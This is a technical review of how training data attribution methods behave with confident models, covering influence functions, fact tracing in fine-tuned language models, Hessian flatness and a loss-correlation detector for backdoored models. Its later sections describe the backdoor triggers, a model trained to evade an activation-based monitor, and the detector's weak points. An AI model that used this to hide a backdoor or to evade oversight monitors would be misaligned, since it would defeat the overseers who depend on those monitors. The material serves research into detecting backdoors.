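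At every percentage of images removed, each renormalized estimator did at least as well on average as its original version. The advantage over plain influence functions narrowed as that percentage rose, while GAS kept its lead over TracIn and TracInCP. Scaling each layer separately usually worked best. The representer-point method did worse than removing images at random, so the researchers left it out of the comparison.

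This is stronger evidence than a ranking that looks sensible, because it measures what happens when a group of examples is missing. However, the test photographs were chosen from those the models already misclassified 10 to 20% of the time, so that small removals would have a visible effect. The result therefore doesn't show how well the method explains predictions that a model almost never gets wrong.

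### Later support and disagreement

Comparing gradients by direction has since become common, though often for reasons other than confidence. *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (2026) includes unit-length gradients among its basic options, alongside raw gradients and gradients adjusted for the Adam optimizer. *Form Over Content In Gradient-Based Data Attribution Methods* (2026) explains that LESS, a method for choosing fine-tuning data, uses cosines because an answer's length affects the size of its gradient, which would otherwise skew the ranking. *Influcoder* (2026) follows LESS to avoid giving too much weight to examples with large gradients.

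*Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025) reports the same contrast as Barshan and colleagues. Influence functions often returned outliers or high-loss images, while gradient cosines returned images that resembled the test image. This supports the diagnosis, but resemblance doesn't prove that those images caused the prediction.

Not everyone agrees that confidently fitted examples should count for more. *A Bayesian Information-Theoretic Approach to Data Attribution* (2026) notes that cosine similarity gives less weight to training examples with high variance, while its own measure, based on lost information, gives them more. Nautiyal questions whether gradients are needed at all. Comparing the model's internal representations worked better for finding planted backdoor examples than any gradient-based score in the test. But that run failed one of its own validity checks, so it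 is weak evidence against renormalization.

A more serious limit appears when one training example contains many predictions. Yu and colleagues taught a language model facts, then tried to trace them back to the documents that stated them. Two of their methods, Grad-Cos and TrackStar, scale each document's gradient to unit length, and both found fewer than 35% of the right documents. This scaling multiplies every token's contribution by the same factor, so a token that the model predicts confidently still contributes as little relative to the document's other tokens as it did before.

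## Tracing facts in a language model: the loss that hides the telling words

A language model makes hundreds of predictions on a training document, one per token, and only a few of them may be of the words that convey a given fact. To test whether gradient methods can still pick out the right documents, Yu and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3.5-4B, a 4-billion-parameter model, on facts they had invented, so they knew which documents the model had learned each fact from. They call the test the Controlled Attribution Benchmark.

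### Invented functions and routing rules

In the first task, each fact concerns a made-up function that returns the same value for every input. For example, f7 always returns v7. The researchers added both names to the vocabulary as new tokens, so neither can have appeared in the pretraining data. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote the documents, each roughly 240 tokens long, in seven genres, including tutorials, test suites and cheat sheets. The queries use phrasing that appears in none of these documents. For example, the model must complete "The output of f7(67) is" with v7.

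The second task teaches rules that send everyday objects to one of two queues, Cedar or Birch. Only one property matters, so a suitcase with a red strap, for example, goes to Birch whether or not it is torn, heavy or locked. Each document states a rule and lists eight worked cases. The queries use new nouns and new combinations of properties.

Yu and colleagues varied the number of documents per fact, N, up to 50, and worded each document differently. In the function task, they could also add one distractor for every real document. A distractor is a single line, such as "The output of g7(12) is v7", that copies the query's phrasing and ends in the right answer but describes a different function.

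Each method's score is its recall. If 50 documents taught a fact, recall is the share of those 50 that appear in the method's top 50. With 50 facts, a random ranking scores 0.02, or 0.01 with distractors.

### How the standard methods did

*TRAK* (Park, Georgiev and colleagues, 2023) approximates a network with a logistic regression whose inputs are the network's gradients, compressed by random projection. It then estimates each example's influence on that simpler model. EK-FAC approximates the inverse Hessian in an influence function one layer at a time, using two much smaller matrices for each layer. *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (2023) was the first paper to use it this way.

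On the function task without distractors, TRAK's recall fell from about 0.9 with one document per fact to below 0.1 with 50, and EK-FAC's fell from 0.70 to 0.45. Apart from variants of TRAK, no other gradient method averaged more than 0.28. Distractors reduced TRAK's recall to almost zero and EK-FAC's average to 0.06. On the routing task, EK-FAC had the highest average of the gradient methods, at only 0.19.

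BM25 is a search formula that counts the words a document shares with the query and gives rare words more weight. It does not use the model. It averaged 1.00 on both tasks without distractors and 0.96 with them.

Confidence does not explain TRAK's decline as N grew. TRAK already differentiates the log-odds and uses confidence only at the end, when it multiplies each document's score by 1 minus the average probability of the document's tokens. Without this weight, the decline was just as steep, from 0.89 to 0.07. With a wider projection, which kept about 127,000 numbers per gradient instead of 4,000, the decline was smaller, from 0.97 to 0.51, so compression seems to cause much of it.

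In the benchmark, every model without distractors trained for about 1,000 steps, so raising N from 1 to 50 also cut the number of times a model saw each document from 200 to four. Plain gradient dot products improved slightly over that range, from 0.01 to 0.11, as one might expect if fewer passes left the real documents with larger gradients.

With distractors, TRAK's confidence weight did do harm. It was below 0.01 for the real documents, which the model had largely memorized, and 0.17 to 0.20 for the distractors, which contain a random number that the model can't predict. This difference put a distractor first for every query. Without the weight, the wider version of TRAK averaged 0.40 instead of 0.00.

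### How the answer word loses its gradient

A document's gradient is the average of the gradients of its predictions. Under cross-entropy, each of those has a factor of 1 − p, where p is the probability the model gives the correct word. Fine-tuning makes p highest for the words that state the fact. Once the model has learned the function, the probability of v7 after "f7 returns" is close to 1, so that prediction adds almost nothing to the document's gradient.

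Suppose that, under the negative log-odds, an answer word matches the query's gradient with a strength of 10 and an irrelevant name matches it with a strength of 1. If the model gives the answer word a probability of 0.999 and the name 0.5, cross-entropy multiplies the strengths by 0.001 and 0.5. The scores become 0.01 and 0.5, so the name counts fifty times as much as the answer word.

To see this in real documents, Yu and colleagues split each document's score by token. In a linear layer, the gradient with respect to the weights is a sum over positions, and each term is the gradient at the layer's output multiplied by the layer's input at that position. Comparing each term with the query's gradient gives each token a score. The activation at one position also carries information about earlier words, so a token's score does not measure the effect of deleting that word.

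For one query in the routing task, the names of items scored highest under cross-entropy in a correct document, which ranked 1,499th out of 1,500. Under the negative log-odds, the words "Cedar" and "Birch" scored highest, and the document rose to 12th. In the function task without distractors, answer tokens appeared in a document's ten highest-scoring positions at 0.2 to 1.3 times the chance rate under cross-entropy, and at 5 to 11 times the chance rate under the negative log-odds.

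### Lost signal and dilution

There are two repairs: changing the loss, and scoring each document by the average of its ten highest token scores. Yu and colleagues tested both on a model trained with distractors and 50 documents per fact, using plain gradient dot products. Recall was 0.01 with neither change, 0.30 with only the top-ten average, 0.35 with only the new loss, and 1.00 with both.

The two repairs address different faults. Cross-entropy removes the signal from the answer word, while averaging dilutes whatever signal remains. One relevant token is 1/12 of a 12-token distractor but only 1/240 of a typical real document, so averaging gives it 20 times as much weight in the distractor. Summing the token scores removes this length penalty without discarding any tokens, which helps to separate the two faults. The table gives recall averaged over different values of N.

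| Task and method | Cross-entropy: average | Cross-entropy: sum | Cross-entropy: top ten | Negative log-odds: average | Negative log-odds: sum | Negative log-odds: top ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Functions, dot products | 0.07 | 0.07 | 0.12 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| Functions, EK-FAC | 0.59 | 0.59 | 0.89 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Functions with distractors, dot products | 0.00 | 0.06 | 0.14 | 0.05 | 0.85 | 0.99 |
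| Functions with distractors, EK-FAC | 0.06 | 0.44 | 0.87 | 0.18 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| Routing rules, dot products | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.05 | 0.22 | 0.22 | 0.31 |
| Routing rules, EK-FAC | 0.19 | 0.19 | 0.35 | 0.48 | 0.48 | 0.55 |

Without distractors, the documents have similar lengths, and changing the loss alone raises the dot-product score from 0.07 to 0.99. Because the two losses differ only in the factor 1 − p, this is the benchmark's clearest evidence that a model's confidence makes the right documents harder to find. With distractors, dot products need both repairs.

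Even under cross-entropy, EK-FAC recovers most of its recall from the top ten tokens alone, plausibly because its inverse Hessian partly restores the lost signal. The curvature estimate comes from cross-entropy gradients, so directions that matter mainly for confident predictions have little curvature, and the inverse magnifies them.

Gradient cosines, which scale each document's gradient to unit length, averaged 0.08 on the function task under cross-entropy and 0.99 under the negative log-odds. With distractors they reached only 0.44. TrackStar, which also scales each document's gradient, averaged 0.13 with distractors even after both repairs. Yu and colleagues suspect that TrackStar's scaling favours short documents, but have not checked this.

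The near-perfect scores with distractors may also be partly due to how the researchers built the documents. A distractor contains the answer once, while a real document repeats it several times, so a method that rewards several strong tokens has an advantage whichever function those tokens describe. Methods don't have this advantage on the routing task, because all its rules share the same two answers and a high score on "Birch" does little to distinguish one rule from another. This may be why no method other than EK-FAC scored above 0.35 there, even with the repairs.

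### Removing documents and retraining

Yu and colleagues also tested the repairs by removing highly ranked examples and retraining, as Hammoudeh and Lowd did with photographs. They used FTRACE-TREX, a set of 1.56 million fill-in-the-blank examples from Wikipedia abstracts, labeled with the facts they state.

The collection comes from *Towards Tracing Factual Knowledge in Language Models Back to the Training Data*, by Akyürek, Bolukbasi and colleagues (2022), who had already encountered vanishing gradients. If a pretrained model knows a fact before fine-tuning, its gradients on that fact stay near zero throughout fine-tuning, leaving nothing to trace. They called this saturation. BM25 beat the gradient methods on their real facts but lost to them on invented facts whose wording varied.

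For the retraining test, Yu and colleagues fine-tuned mT5-small, a language model with 300 million parameters, and chose 50 facts it had learned. For each method, they removed the 11,522 examples it selected and retrained the model on the rest. The table shows how much accuracy on the 50 facts fell compared with retraining on all the examples.

| How the removed examples were chosen | Fall in accuracy (percentage points) | Share of the annotated examples removed |
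|---|---|---|
| TRAK | 8 | 13% |
| TRAK without its confidence weight | 40 | 24% |
| EK-FAC, cross-entropy | 30 | 17% |
| EK-FAC, negative log-odds | 44 | 27% |
| Dot products, cross-entropy | 7 | 8% |
| Dot products, negative log-odds | 22 | 17% |
| BM25 | 15 | 76% |
| All annotated examples | 9 | 100% |

Removing the confidence factor helped all three gradient methods, and TRAK's effect grew almost fivefold. Keeping only the top ten tokens made little further difference.

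Surprisingly, as the last row shows, removing every example annotated as stating one of the facts lowered accuracy by only 9 points, so the model must have been able to answer most of the questions without them. Akyürek and colleagues note that the pretraining data for this family of models included all of Wikipedia, so the model may already have been close to recalling some of the facts. The repaired methods also removed examples that teach the model how to answer a whole type of question. Accuracy on other facts of the same type, such as other people's birthplaces, fell by 8 to 15 points.

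The retraining test therefore supports a narrower claim than the recall test. The repaired scores find examples that matter more to the model's answers, but most of these examples do not state the fact in question. That may be enough for an overseer deciding what to delete. Someone looking for the document that introduced a false claim needs examples that state it, and BM25 found far more of those in this collection.

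### Where the repair may not carry over

The benchmark's queries all have single-token answers. A longer answer spreads the evidence over several predictions, and the model may be sure of some and unsure of others. Someone also has to choose how many tokens to keep, and outside a benchmark there are no known answers to guide the choice. The best number was already larger for the routing task than for the function task.

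Fine-tuning on a small set of documents also produces unusual confidence, and it damaged the models. The three fine-tuned models that Yu and colleagues tested scored between 20% and 34% on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice exam, compared with 49.5% for the base model. Pretraining usually uses each document only a few times. *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining* (2024) applies TrackStar to a model with 8 billion parameters, trained for two passes over 365 million passages. That model's predictions on any one passage are probably less extreme, so changing the loss would help less.

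The negative log-odds restores the gradient for every token the model predicts confidently, including the useless ones. In FTRACE-TREX, every target ends with the same formatting token, which the model predicts almost perfectly. Yu and colleagues left such tokens out of the loss, but to do the same with ordinary text, someone would first have to decide which tokens are only formatting.

Gradients can follow a question's format more closely than its content. *Form Over Content In Gradient-Based Data Attribution Methods* rewrites the questions of five benchmarks in seven answer formats and compares the gradients. Gradients from different benchmarks in the same format had a cosine similarity near 0.4, after a correction for noise, while gradients from the same questions in different kinds of format had a cosine similarity near zero. A gradient-based method can therefore miss relevant content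 even when the gradients are large. The experiment used cross-entropy loss, so it doesn't show whether using the negative log-odds instead would reduce the effect or make it worse.

BM25 is also hard to beat on speed. It ranked the benchmark's documents in seconds, while computing the EK-FAC scores for 5,000 documents took about 39 hours on one graphics processor. But BM25 depends on shared words. *FASTTRACK* (2024) reports that its precision and recall on FTRACE-TREX dropped sharply when the queries were paraphrased. BM25 also gives the same ranking whether or not the model was trained on a document.

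### Influence in pretraining

In *Under the Influence*, Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) tested influence functions on pretraining. They trained small GPT-2-type models from scratch on 68 million to 5.6 billion tokens, once with all the data and once without the sentences relevant to a chosen property. They then kept only the test cases that the model trained on all the data got right and the other model got wrong, and checked whether three influence methods ranked the removed sentences highly.

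To isolate the property, they took each training sentence's influence on the correct test sentence, such as "Paris is in France", and subtracted its influence on a wrong version, such as "Paris is in Germany". This often worked for grammar. Up to 86% of the top ten sentences contained the tested construction in one case, though the best figure for another construction was 30%. The method worked less well for facts. At most 35% of the top ten sentences mentioned both halves of the fact when the model was trained on a mixed collection of texts, and at most 26% did when it was trained on Wikipedia.

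In the Wikipedia model, 66% of the top ten sentences named only one of the two names in the fact, such as Paris without France. In a pattern that resembles the trouble with distractors, about 22% of the top sentences were fragments without a verb, such as "Buenos Aires, October 23." Sindlinger and colleagues blame unit-length scaling, which gives a single name more weight when a text contains little else. Averaging is a different operation, but it can also favour short texts over longer ones that contain the evidence.

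The study does not show whether confidence contributed, because it neither compares cross-entropy with the negative log-odds nor reports how confident the models were. The Wikipedia model was correct on only about 20% of the facts that its training data supported, so extreme confidence seems unlikely to explain most of its misses. Removing the relevant sentences lowered that figure by only 3.2 points, which suggests that, as in FTRACE-TREX, the models often drew on indirect evidence. The models were small, and the researchers trained each one with a single random seed.

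A study of grammar gives stronger evidence that influence scores matter in pretraining. In *Where's the Indirect Evidence?*, Dai, Zhou and colleagues (2026) trained five 67-million-parameter models on Wikipedia and ranked the training sentences by influence, using EK-FAC corrected for gradient size. For each of 15 grammatical phenomena, they set aside sentences that contained the phenomenon directly, removed the 60,000 most influential of the rest and retrained. For all 15, accuracy fell further than it did after removing similar random sentences, by a median of about 12 percentage points.

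Dai and colleagues' measure of the model's preference also has a confidence factor. It compares a grammatical sentence with an ungrammatical one, and its gradient shrinks when the model already prefers the grammatical sentence by a wide margin. They chose it to concentrate on weak preferences, and the largest falls in accuracy generally came from phenomena the models had learned poorly. They averaged over hundreds of sentence pairs, so the pairs the model was surest of had the least influence on which sentences ranked highest. To find where a firmly established behaviour came from, an overseer would need to remove the factor from the queries as well as from the documents.

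## Flat directions in weight space, and a detector that uses them

The model's confidence hid the planted images and the fact-bearing documents by shrinking their gradients. But influence functions also use the inverse Hessian, which divides each direction's contribution by the curvature of the loss in that direction. Flatness therefore has the opposite effect here, making the estimate huge when the curvature is near zero and undefined when it is exactly zero.

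Suppose a model has two weights, and the loss has a curvature of 100 along one and 0.01 along the other. The inverse Hessian multiplies their contributions to influence by 0.01 and 100. If a training example and a test input both have a slope of 1 along each weight, the example's influence on the test input is 100.01, leaving out the constant 1/n. Nearly all of that comes from the weight that barely affects the average loss. The estimate is also unstable, because mistaking the curvature of 0.01 for 0.02 halves it, and mistaking it for −0.01 reverses its sign.

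### How much of a network is flat

By some standards, almost every direction in a trained network is flat. *Traversing the solution space of neural networks with Hessian Null Space Continuation* (2026) computes all the Hessian eigenvalues of small recurrent networks with 4,611 weights. The curvature is so concentrated that the effective number of curved directions is about 23. The remaining eigenvalues decline smoothly over nine orders of magnitude, with no gap between curved and flat directions, so the number that count as flat depends on the threshold a researcher picks.

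Confidence adds to this flatness, because the Hessian vanishes as predictions converge to the correct labels. But much of the flatness is unrelated to confidence. *Flat oceans* (2026) finds that, in three small digit classifiers, the network's function, and therefore its loss, barely changes along almost all the directions with numerically zero Hessian curvature.

*Eigenvalues of the Hessian in Deep Learning* (2026) shows that a flat direction has zero curvature at a local minimum but not necessarily elsewhere, and training often stops before reaching a minimum. A direction with zero curvature isn't always flat, either. For example, the function x⁴ has zero curvature at x = 0 but rises on both sides.

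### Damping

The usual remedy is damping, which adds a constant λ to the curvature in every direction before inverting it. With λ = 1, the multipliers in the two-weight example become 1/101 and 1/1.01, or about 0.01 and 0.99. The influence falls from about 100 to 1. Mistaking a curvature of 0.01 for 0.02 or −0.01 now changes the influence by only about 1 or 2%.

Damping alone fails if some direction has negative curvature as large as λ. *Revisiting Data Attribution for Influence Functions* (2025) therefore recommends replacing the Hessian with the Gauss-Newton matrix, which keeps only the curvature with respect to the logits and maps it back to the weights through the Jacobian. This matrix has no negative eigenvalues, so adding any positive λ makes it invertible.

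The estimate now depends on λ as well as on the model. Lowering λ from 1 to 0.1 raises the influence in the example from 1 to about 9. Directions with curvature far below λ all get nearly the same multiplier, 1/λ. If a model becomes so confident that the curvature in every direction is far below λ, the damped influence function reduces to a plain dot product of gradients divided by λ, and loses the curvature correction that helped EK-FAC find some of the documents in the fact-tracing benchmark.

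### What damped estimates approximate

In an early test, Basu, Pope and Feizi (2020) compared influence estimates with actual retraining in *Influence Functions in Deep Learning Are Fragile*. They used a network small enough to compute its exact Hessian, with one hidden layer of five units, and trained it on the Iris dataset of flower measurements. With weight decay, the estimated and true effects of removing training examples had a rank correlation of 0.97. Without weight decay, the Hessian was singular, meaning it had no inverse, so they added damping of 0.001. The correlation was then only 0.508.

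Weight decay adds a constant to the curvature in every direction, just as damping does. It probably worked better because it also constrains the retrained network, whereas damping changes only the estimate and leaves the retrained network free to move far in flat directions.

Network size was a problem as well as flatness. Widening the hidden layers from 8 to 50 units lowered the correlation from 0.82 to 0.56, and adding layers lowered it too. Basu and colleagues partly blamed the deeper networks' higher curvature, which makes a linear forecast less accurate.

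Bae, Ng and colleagues (2022) argued in *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?* that damped estimates are accurate answers to a different question. They showed that damping is equivalent to penalizing the distance the weights move from their trained values. A damped estimate therefore approximates the result of downweighting one example and continuing to train the model, with penalties for moving the weights and for changing the predictions on the training data. They called this result the proximal Bregman response function (PBRF).

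They trained several networks on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, and removed random training examples one at a time. The table shows how well influence estimates correlated with the change in test loss, measured in three ways.

| Network | Retraining from scratch | Retraining from the trained weights | PBRF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected | −0.55 | 0.22 | 0.98 |
| LeNet | −0.19 | 0.32 | 0.93 |
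| AlexNet | −0.16 | 0.51 | 0.99 |
| VGG13 | 0.45 | −0.28 | 0.98 |
| ResNet-20 | 0.09 | 0.02 | 0.81 |

*Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* adopts the same interpretation for much larger models. This interpretation gives damped estimates a precise meaning, but an overseer may instead want to know what a model would have done had it never seen a document. That is a question about retraining, and the table gives little reason to trust an influence estimate to answer it. The low-loss penalty also remains under the PBRF, because reducing the weight of a confidently fitted example barely changes a model that has to stay close to where it is.

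### Sampling nearby models

Damping still requires some approximation of the Hessian and its inverse. Kreer, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Bayesian Influence Functions for Hessian-Free Data Attribution*, avoid both by drawing many slightly different versions of the model. The probability of drawing a set of weights w is proportional to

exp(−L(w) − (γ/2) × ‖w − w*‖²)

Here L is the total training loss, w* is the trained weights, and γ controls how close the draws stay to w*. In practice, the sampler starts at w* and takes small steps. Each step moves the weights towards lower loss, pulls them back towards w* and adds random noise. At each step the researchers record the loss on every example they are studying. The Bayesian influence of one example on another is minus the covariance of their losses across the draws.

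To see why a covariance measures influence, suppose the weight on example i increases by a small amount, δ. Each draw's probability changes by a factor of exp(−δ × its loss on i), so draws with a high loss on i become rarer. If those draws also tend to have a high loss on the test input, the average test loss falls, to a first approximation, by δ times the covariance of the two losses.

This method is closely related to damping. If the draws form a roughly Gaussian cloud around a minimum, their covariance matrix is Σ = (H + γI)⁻¹, where H is the Hessian of the total loss. The covariance of the two losses is then approximately

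g_iᵀ Σ g_test + ½ × trace(H_i Σ H_test Σ) + …

The leading term is the damped influence function, apart from its sign convention, with γ as the damping. The next term comes from the curvatures of the two losses, H_i and H_test. It can be nonzero even when both gradients are zero, if the losses curve in some of the same directions. Kreer and colleagues acknowledge that real networks violate the assumptions behind this expansion, but the covariance itself doesn't depend on those assumptions.

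Sampling weights with a finite spread can recover a signal that the gradient misses, but only if some draws leave the plateau. Suppose a model has a margin of 10 on some input, and the margin varies across draws with a standard deviation of 1. The slope at the trained weights predicts that the loss will vary by 0.000045, and the true figure is about 0.0001, which is still tiny. If the standard deviation is 5 instead, the slope predicts 0.00023, but the true figure is about 0.4. In about one draw in 44, the margin falls below zero and the model changes its answer.

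Kreer and colleagues retrained models on random subsets of the data and measured how well each method predicted the resulting losses, with mixed results. On CIFAR-10, Bayesian influence roughly matched EK-FAC, which ran about five times faster. They trained those image classifiers with label smoothing, which limits confidence, so the result is weak evidence about very confident models. On a small language model, Bayesian influence scored 0.110 even after a wide search for good settings, compared with 0.221 for EK-FAC and 0.198 for plain gradient dot products. The scores varied a lot between runs, with standard deviations of 0.11 to 0.13.

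### Flagging inputs that no trusted example explains

*Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (Keenan, Leckie and Erfani, 2026) uses this covariance to monitor a deployed model. The monitor is meant to catch outputs that come from abnormal internal processing, such as a backdoor, even when they look plausible. It needs the trained weights and a set of trusted examples on which the model is known to work normally, but not the training data.

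The detector draws 1,000 to 2,000 nearby versions of the model and records the loss on every trusted example and every new input. Because a new input has no label, the detector uses the original model's answer as the target. Each input has a loss trace, which is the list of its losses across the draws. If a new input's trace rises and falls with those of the trusted examples, the model probably processes them in similar ways. If the traces are only weakly related, the detector flags the input.

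They compare traces by correlation rather than covariance, because triggered inputs tend to have unusually variable losses, and the extra variance can dominate a covariance score. Correlation divides the covariance by the two standard deviations. In the leading term, this also cancels the factor 1 − p, as scaling gradients to unit length does. A confident answer can therefore still produce a strong correlation, a benefit they don't discuss.

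Like unit-length scaling, the correlation fails if rounding leaves only zeros, which here means a loss of exactly zero in every draw. *The Loss Kernel* (Adam, Furman and Hoogland, 2025), which develops a closely related method, sets the correlation to zero when this happens. A detector that followed this rule would flag an ordinary input just because the model was extremely sure of it.

### Must a hidden mechanism sit in flat directions?

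Keenan and colleagues give a geometric argument for why the method should work. Moving the weights in a sharp direction of the trusted loss damages normal predictions, so a hidden mechanism that leaves normal accuracy intact must lie mostly in flat directions. Normal inputs rely on the sharp directions, so the gradients of triggered and trusted inputs have little in common, and the losses on the two kinds of input vary independently.

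The claim about damage holds for small moves from a minimum, where the loss rises by half the curvature times the squared distance. In the two-weight example, a move of 0.1 adds 0.5 to the loss in the sharp direction and 0.00005 in the flat one. The claim is less reliable for confident models, because their curvature can be so low that even weights needed for normal behaviour look flat.

A direction along which the network's function never changes can't hold a hidden mechanism, and *Flat oceans* suggests that many flat directions may be close to this. The argument depends on directions that are flat for normal inputs but not for triggered ones, which can exist. For example, if the corner of every normal picture is black, the weights applied to the corner pixels have no effect on normal predictions, but they matter when something bright appears there.

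The argument applies most directly when an attacker modifies a finished model, because the backdoor is then a distinct change to the weights that must leave normal predictions unchanged. It applies less directly when a network learns the backdoor and its normal task together, because the two can come to share weights.

Even if the weight change is confined to flat directions, the gradient of a triggered input may not be, because a triggered image still passes through layers that normal images use. Keenan and colleagues checked this on a digit classifier with about 12,500 weights, which they trained normally and then fine-tuned to contain a backdoor. They ordered the directions from sharpest to flattest. The sharpest 208 held 90% of the squared length of the normal images' gradients, but reaching 90% for triggered images took the sharpest 1,605.

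The triggered gradients extend further into the flat directions, but 1,605 is only about 13% of all directions, so most of their length still lies in the sharper part of the spectrum. The change in the weights was much flatter. That is weaker support than it seems, because most directions are flat and a random change would be mostly flat too. Fine-tuning the same network on normal images would show how much of the effect is specific to the backdoor.

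### When gradients leak between directions

If trusted gradients lay entirely in sharp directions and triggered gradients entirely in flat ones, the leading term of their covariance would be exactly zero. Real gradients overlap, and the two-weight example shows how much a small overlap can matter. Suppose trusted and normal inputs have the gradient (1, 0.1), mostly in the sharp direction, and a triggered input has the gradient (0.1, 1). With damping of 1, the multipliers are 0.01 and 0.99, which gives:

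| Comparison with a trusted input | Covariance | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Normal input | 0.02 | 1.00 |
| Triggered input | 0.10 | 0.71 |

By covariance, the triggered input looks five times as closely related to the trusted data as the normal input does. Correlation correctly ranks the normal input as closer, but the triggered input's correlation with the trusted data is still high, at 0.71. Without any curvature weighting, the cosine between the trusted and triggered gradients would be only 0.20. The inverse Hessian makes detection harder here because it magnifies the small flat component that these two gradients share.

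A real network has thousands of flat directions, so the small flat components of trusted and triggered gradients are less likely to line up. Keenan and colleagues derive a general condition that allows for overlap. Detection succeeds if the square of the ratio between normal and triggered images' correlations with trusted images exceeds 1. In their digit classifier this square was 1.15, so normal images correlated with trusted ones only about 7% more strongly than triggered images did.

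That figure rests on the assumption that the gradients never point in opposite ways along any direction. But triggered gradients pointed the same way as trusted ones less often than normal gradients did, so which way the gradients point may matter more than the division between sharp and flat directions.

The settings of the main experiments also suggest that the sampler treated most directions almost equally. The pull towards the trained weights was so strong that halving a direction's multiplier took a curvature in the average loss of about 100 on images and about 5,000 on language models. Few directions are likely to be that sharp.

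Adam and colleagues give a simpler explanation that doesn't depend on flatness. They prove that if two tasks share no weights, the losses on their examples have zero covariance. They then trained a small transformer on addition and division modulo 97, with separate symbols for each task. Covariances between the tasks clustered narrowly around zero, while those within each task were much larger. Adam and colleagues doubt that real networks separate mechanisms this neatly, since the same weights often serve several purposes. Still, a backdoor that depends partly on its own weights would weaken the correlation whether those weights were sharp or flat.

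### How well the detector works

Keenan and colleagues tested the detector on image classifiers from BackdoorBench, a public collection of models with known backdoors. The tests covered seven attacks and four datasets, with 5% of the training images poisoned. They scored each defence with the defence effectiveness rating, which rises when the defence stops attacks and falls when it reduces accuracy on normal images. A defence that does nothing scores 0.5, and a perfect one scores 1 if the attack always worked without it.

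| Method | Average rating |
|---|---|
| Best earlier defence (STRIP) | 0.83 |
| Correlation, averaged over all trusted images | 0.89 |
| Correlation with the best-matching class | 0.91 |
| Concordance with the best-matching class | 0.93 |
| Comparing all test inputs with each other as well | 0.97 |

Concordance is a stricter form of correlation that also penalizes differences in the average and variability of two loss traces. This helps with detection because the researchers noticed that changing the weights often raises the loss more on triggered inputs than on normal ones. But concordance is also more affected by confidence than correlation is, since two normal inputs with very different confidence can have very different losses.

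The method in the last row needs all the test inputs at once. It probably scores highest because triggered inputs resemble one another, so it would help less against a single attack.

These ratings overstate how well the detectors would perform in use. For each detector, including STRIP, the researchers chose the threshold that gave the highest rating, which they could do only because they knew which inputs carried triggers. They suggest that a user could instead set the threshold to flag, say, 5% of trusted examples.

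The methods did poorly in some cases. On Tiny-ImageNet, which has 200 classes, both correlation methods scored 0.50 against one attack, no better than doing nothing, while concordance scored 0.77 and an earlier defence scored 0.999. When only 0.1% of the training images were poisoned, the best version that judges inputs one at a time averaged 0.63, compared with 0.59 for the best earlier defence. Part of that drop may come from how the score works, because a defence has less to prevent when the attack rarely succeeds.

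The detector did even better on language models. The researchers fine-tuned Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B to give a fixed hostile reply when a trigger was present. The detector's AUROC, the chance that it ranks a random triggered input as more suspicious than a random normal one, was at least 0.98 in every setting. On a model with extra training to make its triggered activations look normal, the best activation-based detector scored 0.91, while the loss correlations scored 1.00.

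The language tests have an important confound. The triggered reply was always the same short phrase, while normal replies were ordinary answers, and the detector measures the loss on whatever the model wrote. The detector could therefore have separated the two by their text alone, without detecting anything unusual about how the model produced them. The model with disguised activations didn't evade this detector, but it was trained against an activation-based one, so the result doesn't show what would happen if an attacker targeted loss correlations directly.

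A test with identical outputs partly addresses the first concern. A language model judged sums as true or false in the style of one of two characters, one of whom follows a wrong rule for addition. With only the accurate character's examples as trusted data, the version of the detector that compares all inputs with each other perfectly separated the two characters' examples. But the prompts included the characters' names, so differences in the input could still have helped.

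### Computing time and trusted data

Sampling makes the method slow. On one H100 graphics processor, it took 0.12 seconds per image with 2,000 draws, compared with 0.003 seconds for STRIP. It took about 12 seconds per input on Gemma and 26 seconds on Llama, whereas activation-based detectors took about 0.1 seconds on Gemma. In one image test, 250 draws worked nearly as well as 2,000 and would cut the time to about 0.015 seconds per image. Keenan and colleagues suggest running a faster detector first and using theirs only on the inputs it flags.

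The trusted set can be small. In the same test, 50 images were enough for an AUROC of 0.988. But the overseer has to trust how the model processes those images, and can't establish that from correct outputs alone. When 5% of the trusted images secretly contained the same trigger as the test inputs, AUROC fell from 0.984 to 0.931 with the simple average, and from 0.997 to 0.878 with the best-matching class. The second method's AUROC fell more because the contaminated images can make up much of the class that a triggered input matches. Contamination with a different trigger had almost no effect.

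The trusted set must also cover the model's legitimate behaviour. The detector treated the character with the wrong addition rule as an anomaly, even though it was a trained behaviour missing from the trusted data rather than an attack. The detector could also flag an unusual but harmless request, which someone would then have to investigate by other means.

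## Gradient-based anomaly detection: which loss is differentiated decides what is quiet

Keenan and colleagues' detector runs a thousand or more nearby versions of a model. Other detectors take the gradient of a single model on a new input and check whether its size or direction is unusual. A new input has no label, so the designer must choose which loss to differentiate. That choice determines whether a confident model produces a large gradient or a tiny one.

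Researchers have mostly tried gradient-based anomaly detection on out-of-distribution inputs, which are unlike the model's training data. A classifier trained only on vehicles has to label a photograph of a mushroom as some kind of vehicle, and it may do so confidently. The detector should flag the photograph before anyone relies on the label.

### Measuring the distance from an undecided answer

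Huang, Geng and Li (2021), in *On the Importance of Gradients for Detecting Distributional Shifts in the Wild*, chose a loss that measures how far the model is from being undecided. Let u be the uniform distribution, which gives each of C classes a probability of 1/C. Their detector, GradNorm, differentiates the Kullback–Leibler divergence between u and the model's probabilities p:

D = −(1/C) × (log p_1 + … + log p_C) − log C

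The last term is a constant. The rest is the cross-entropy loss averaged over all C possible labels. For label i, cross-entropy has the gradient p − e_i at the logits. Averaging over the labels leaves p as it is and turns the one-hot lists e_i into u, so

gradient of D = p − u

This is zero when the model is completely undecided and largest when it puts all its probability on one class. The table compares it with other choices for a ten-class classifier that spreads the probability left over from its top class evenly over the other nine. Each entry is the sum of the absolute values of the gradient at the logits.

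| Quantity differentiated | Gradient at the logits | Top probability 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.9999 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy of the model's own answer | p − e_y | 1.8 | 1.0 | 0.2 | 0.0002 |
| Divergence from uniform | p − u | 0 | 0.8 | 1.6 | 1.7998 |
| Energy (logarithm of the summed exponentials of the logits) | p | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Top logit | e_y | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

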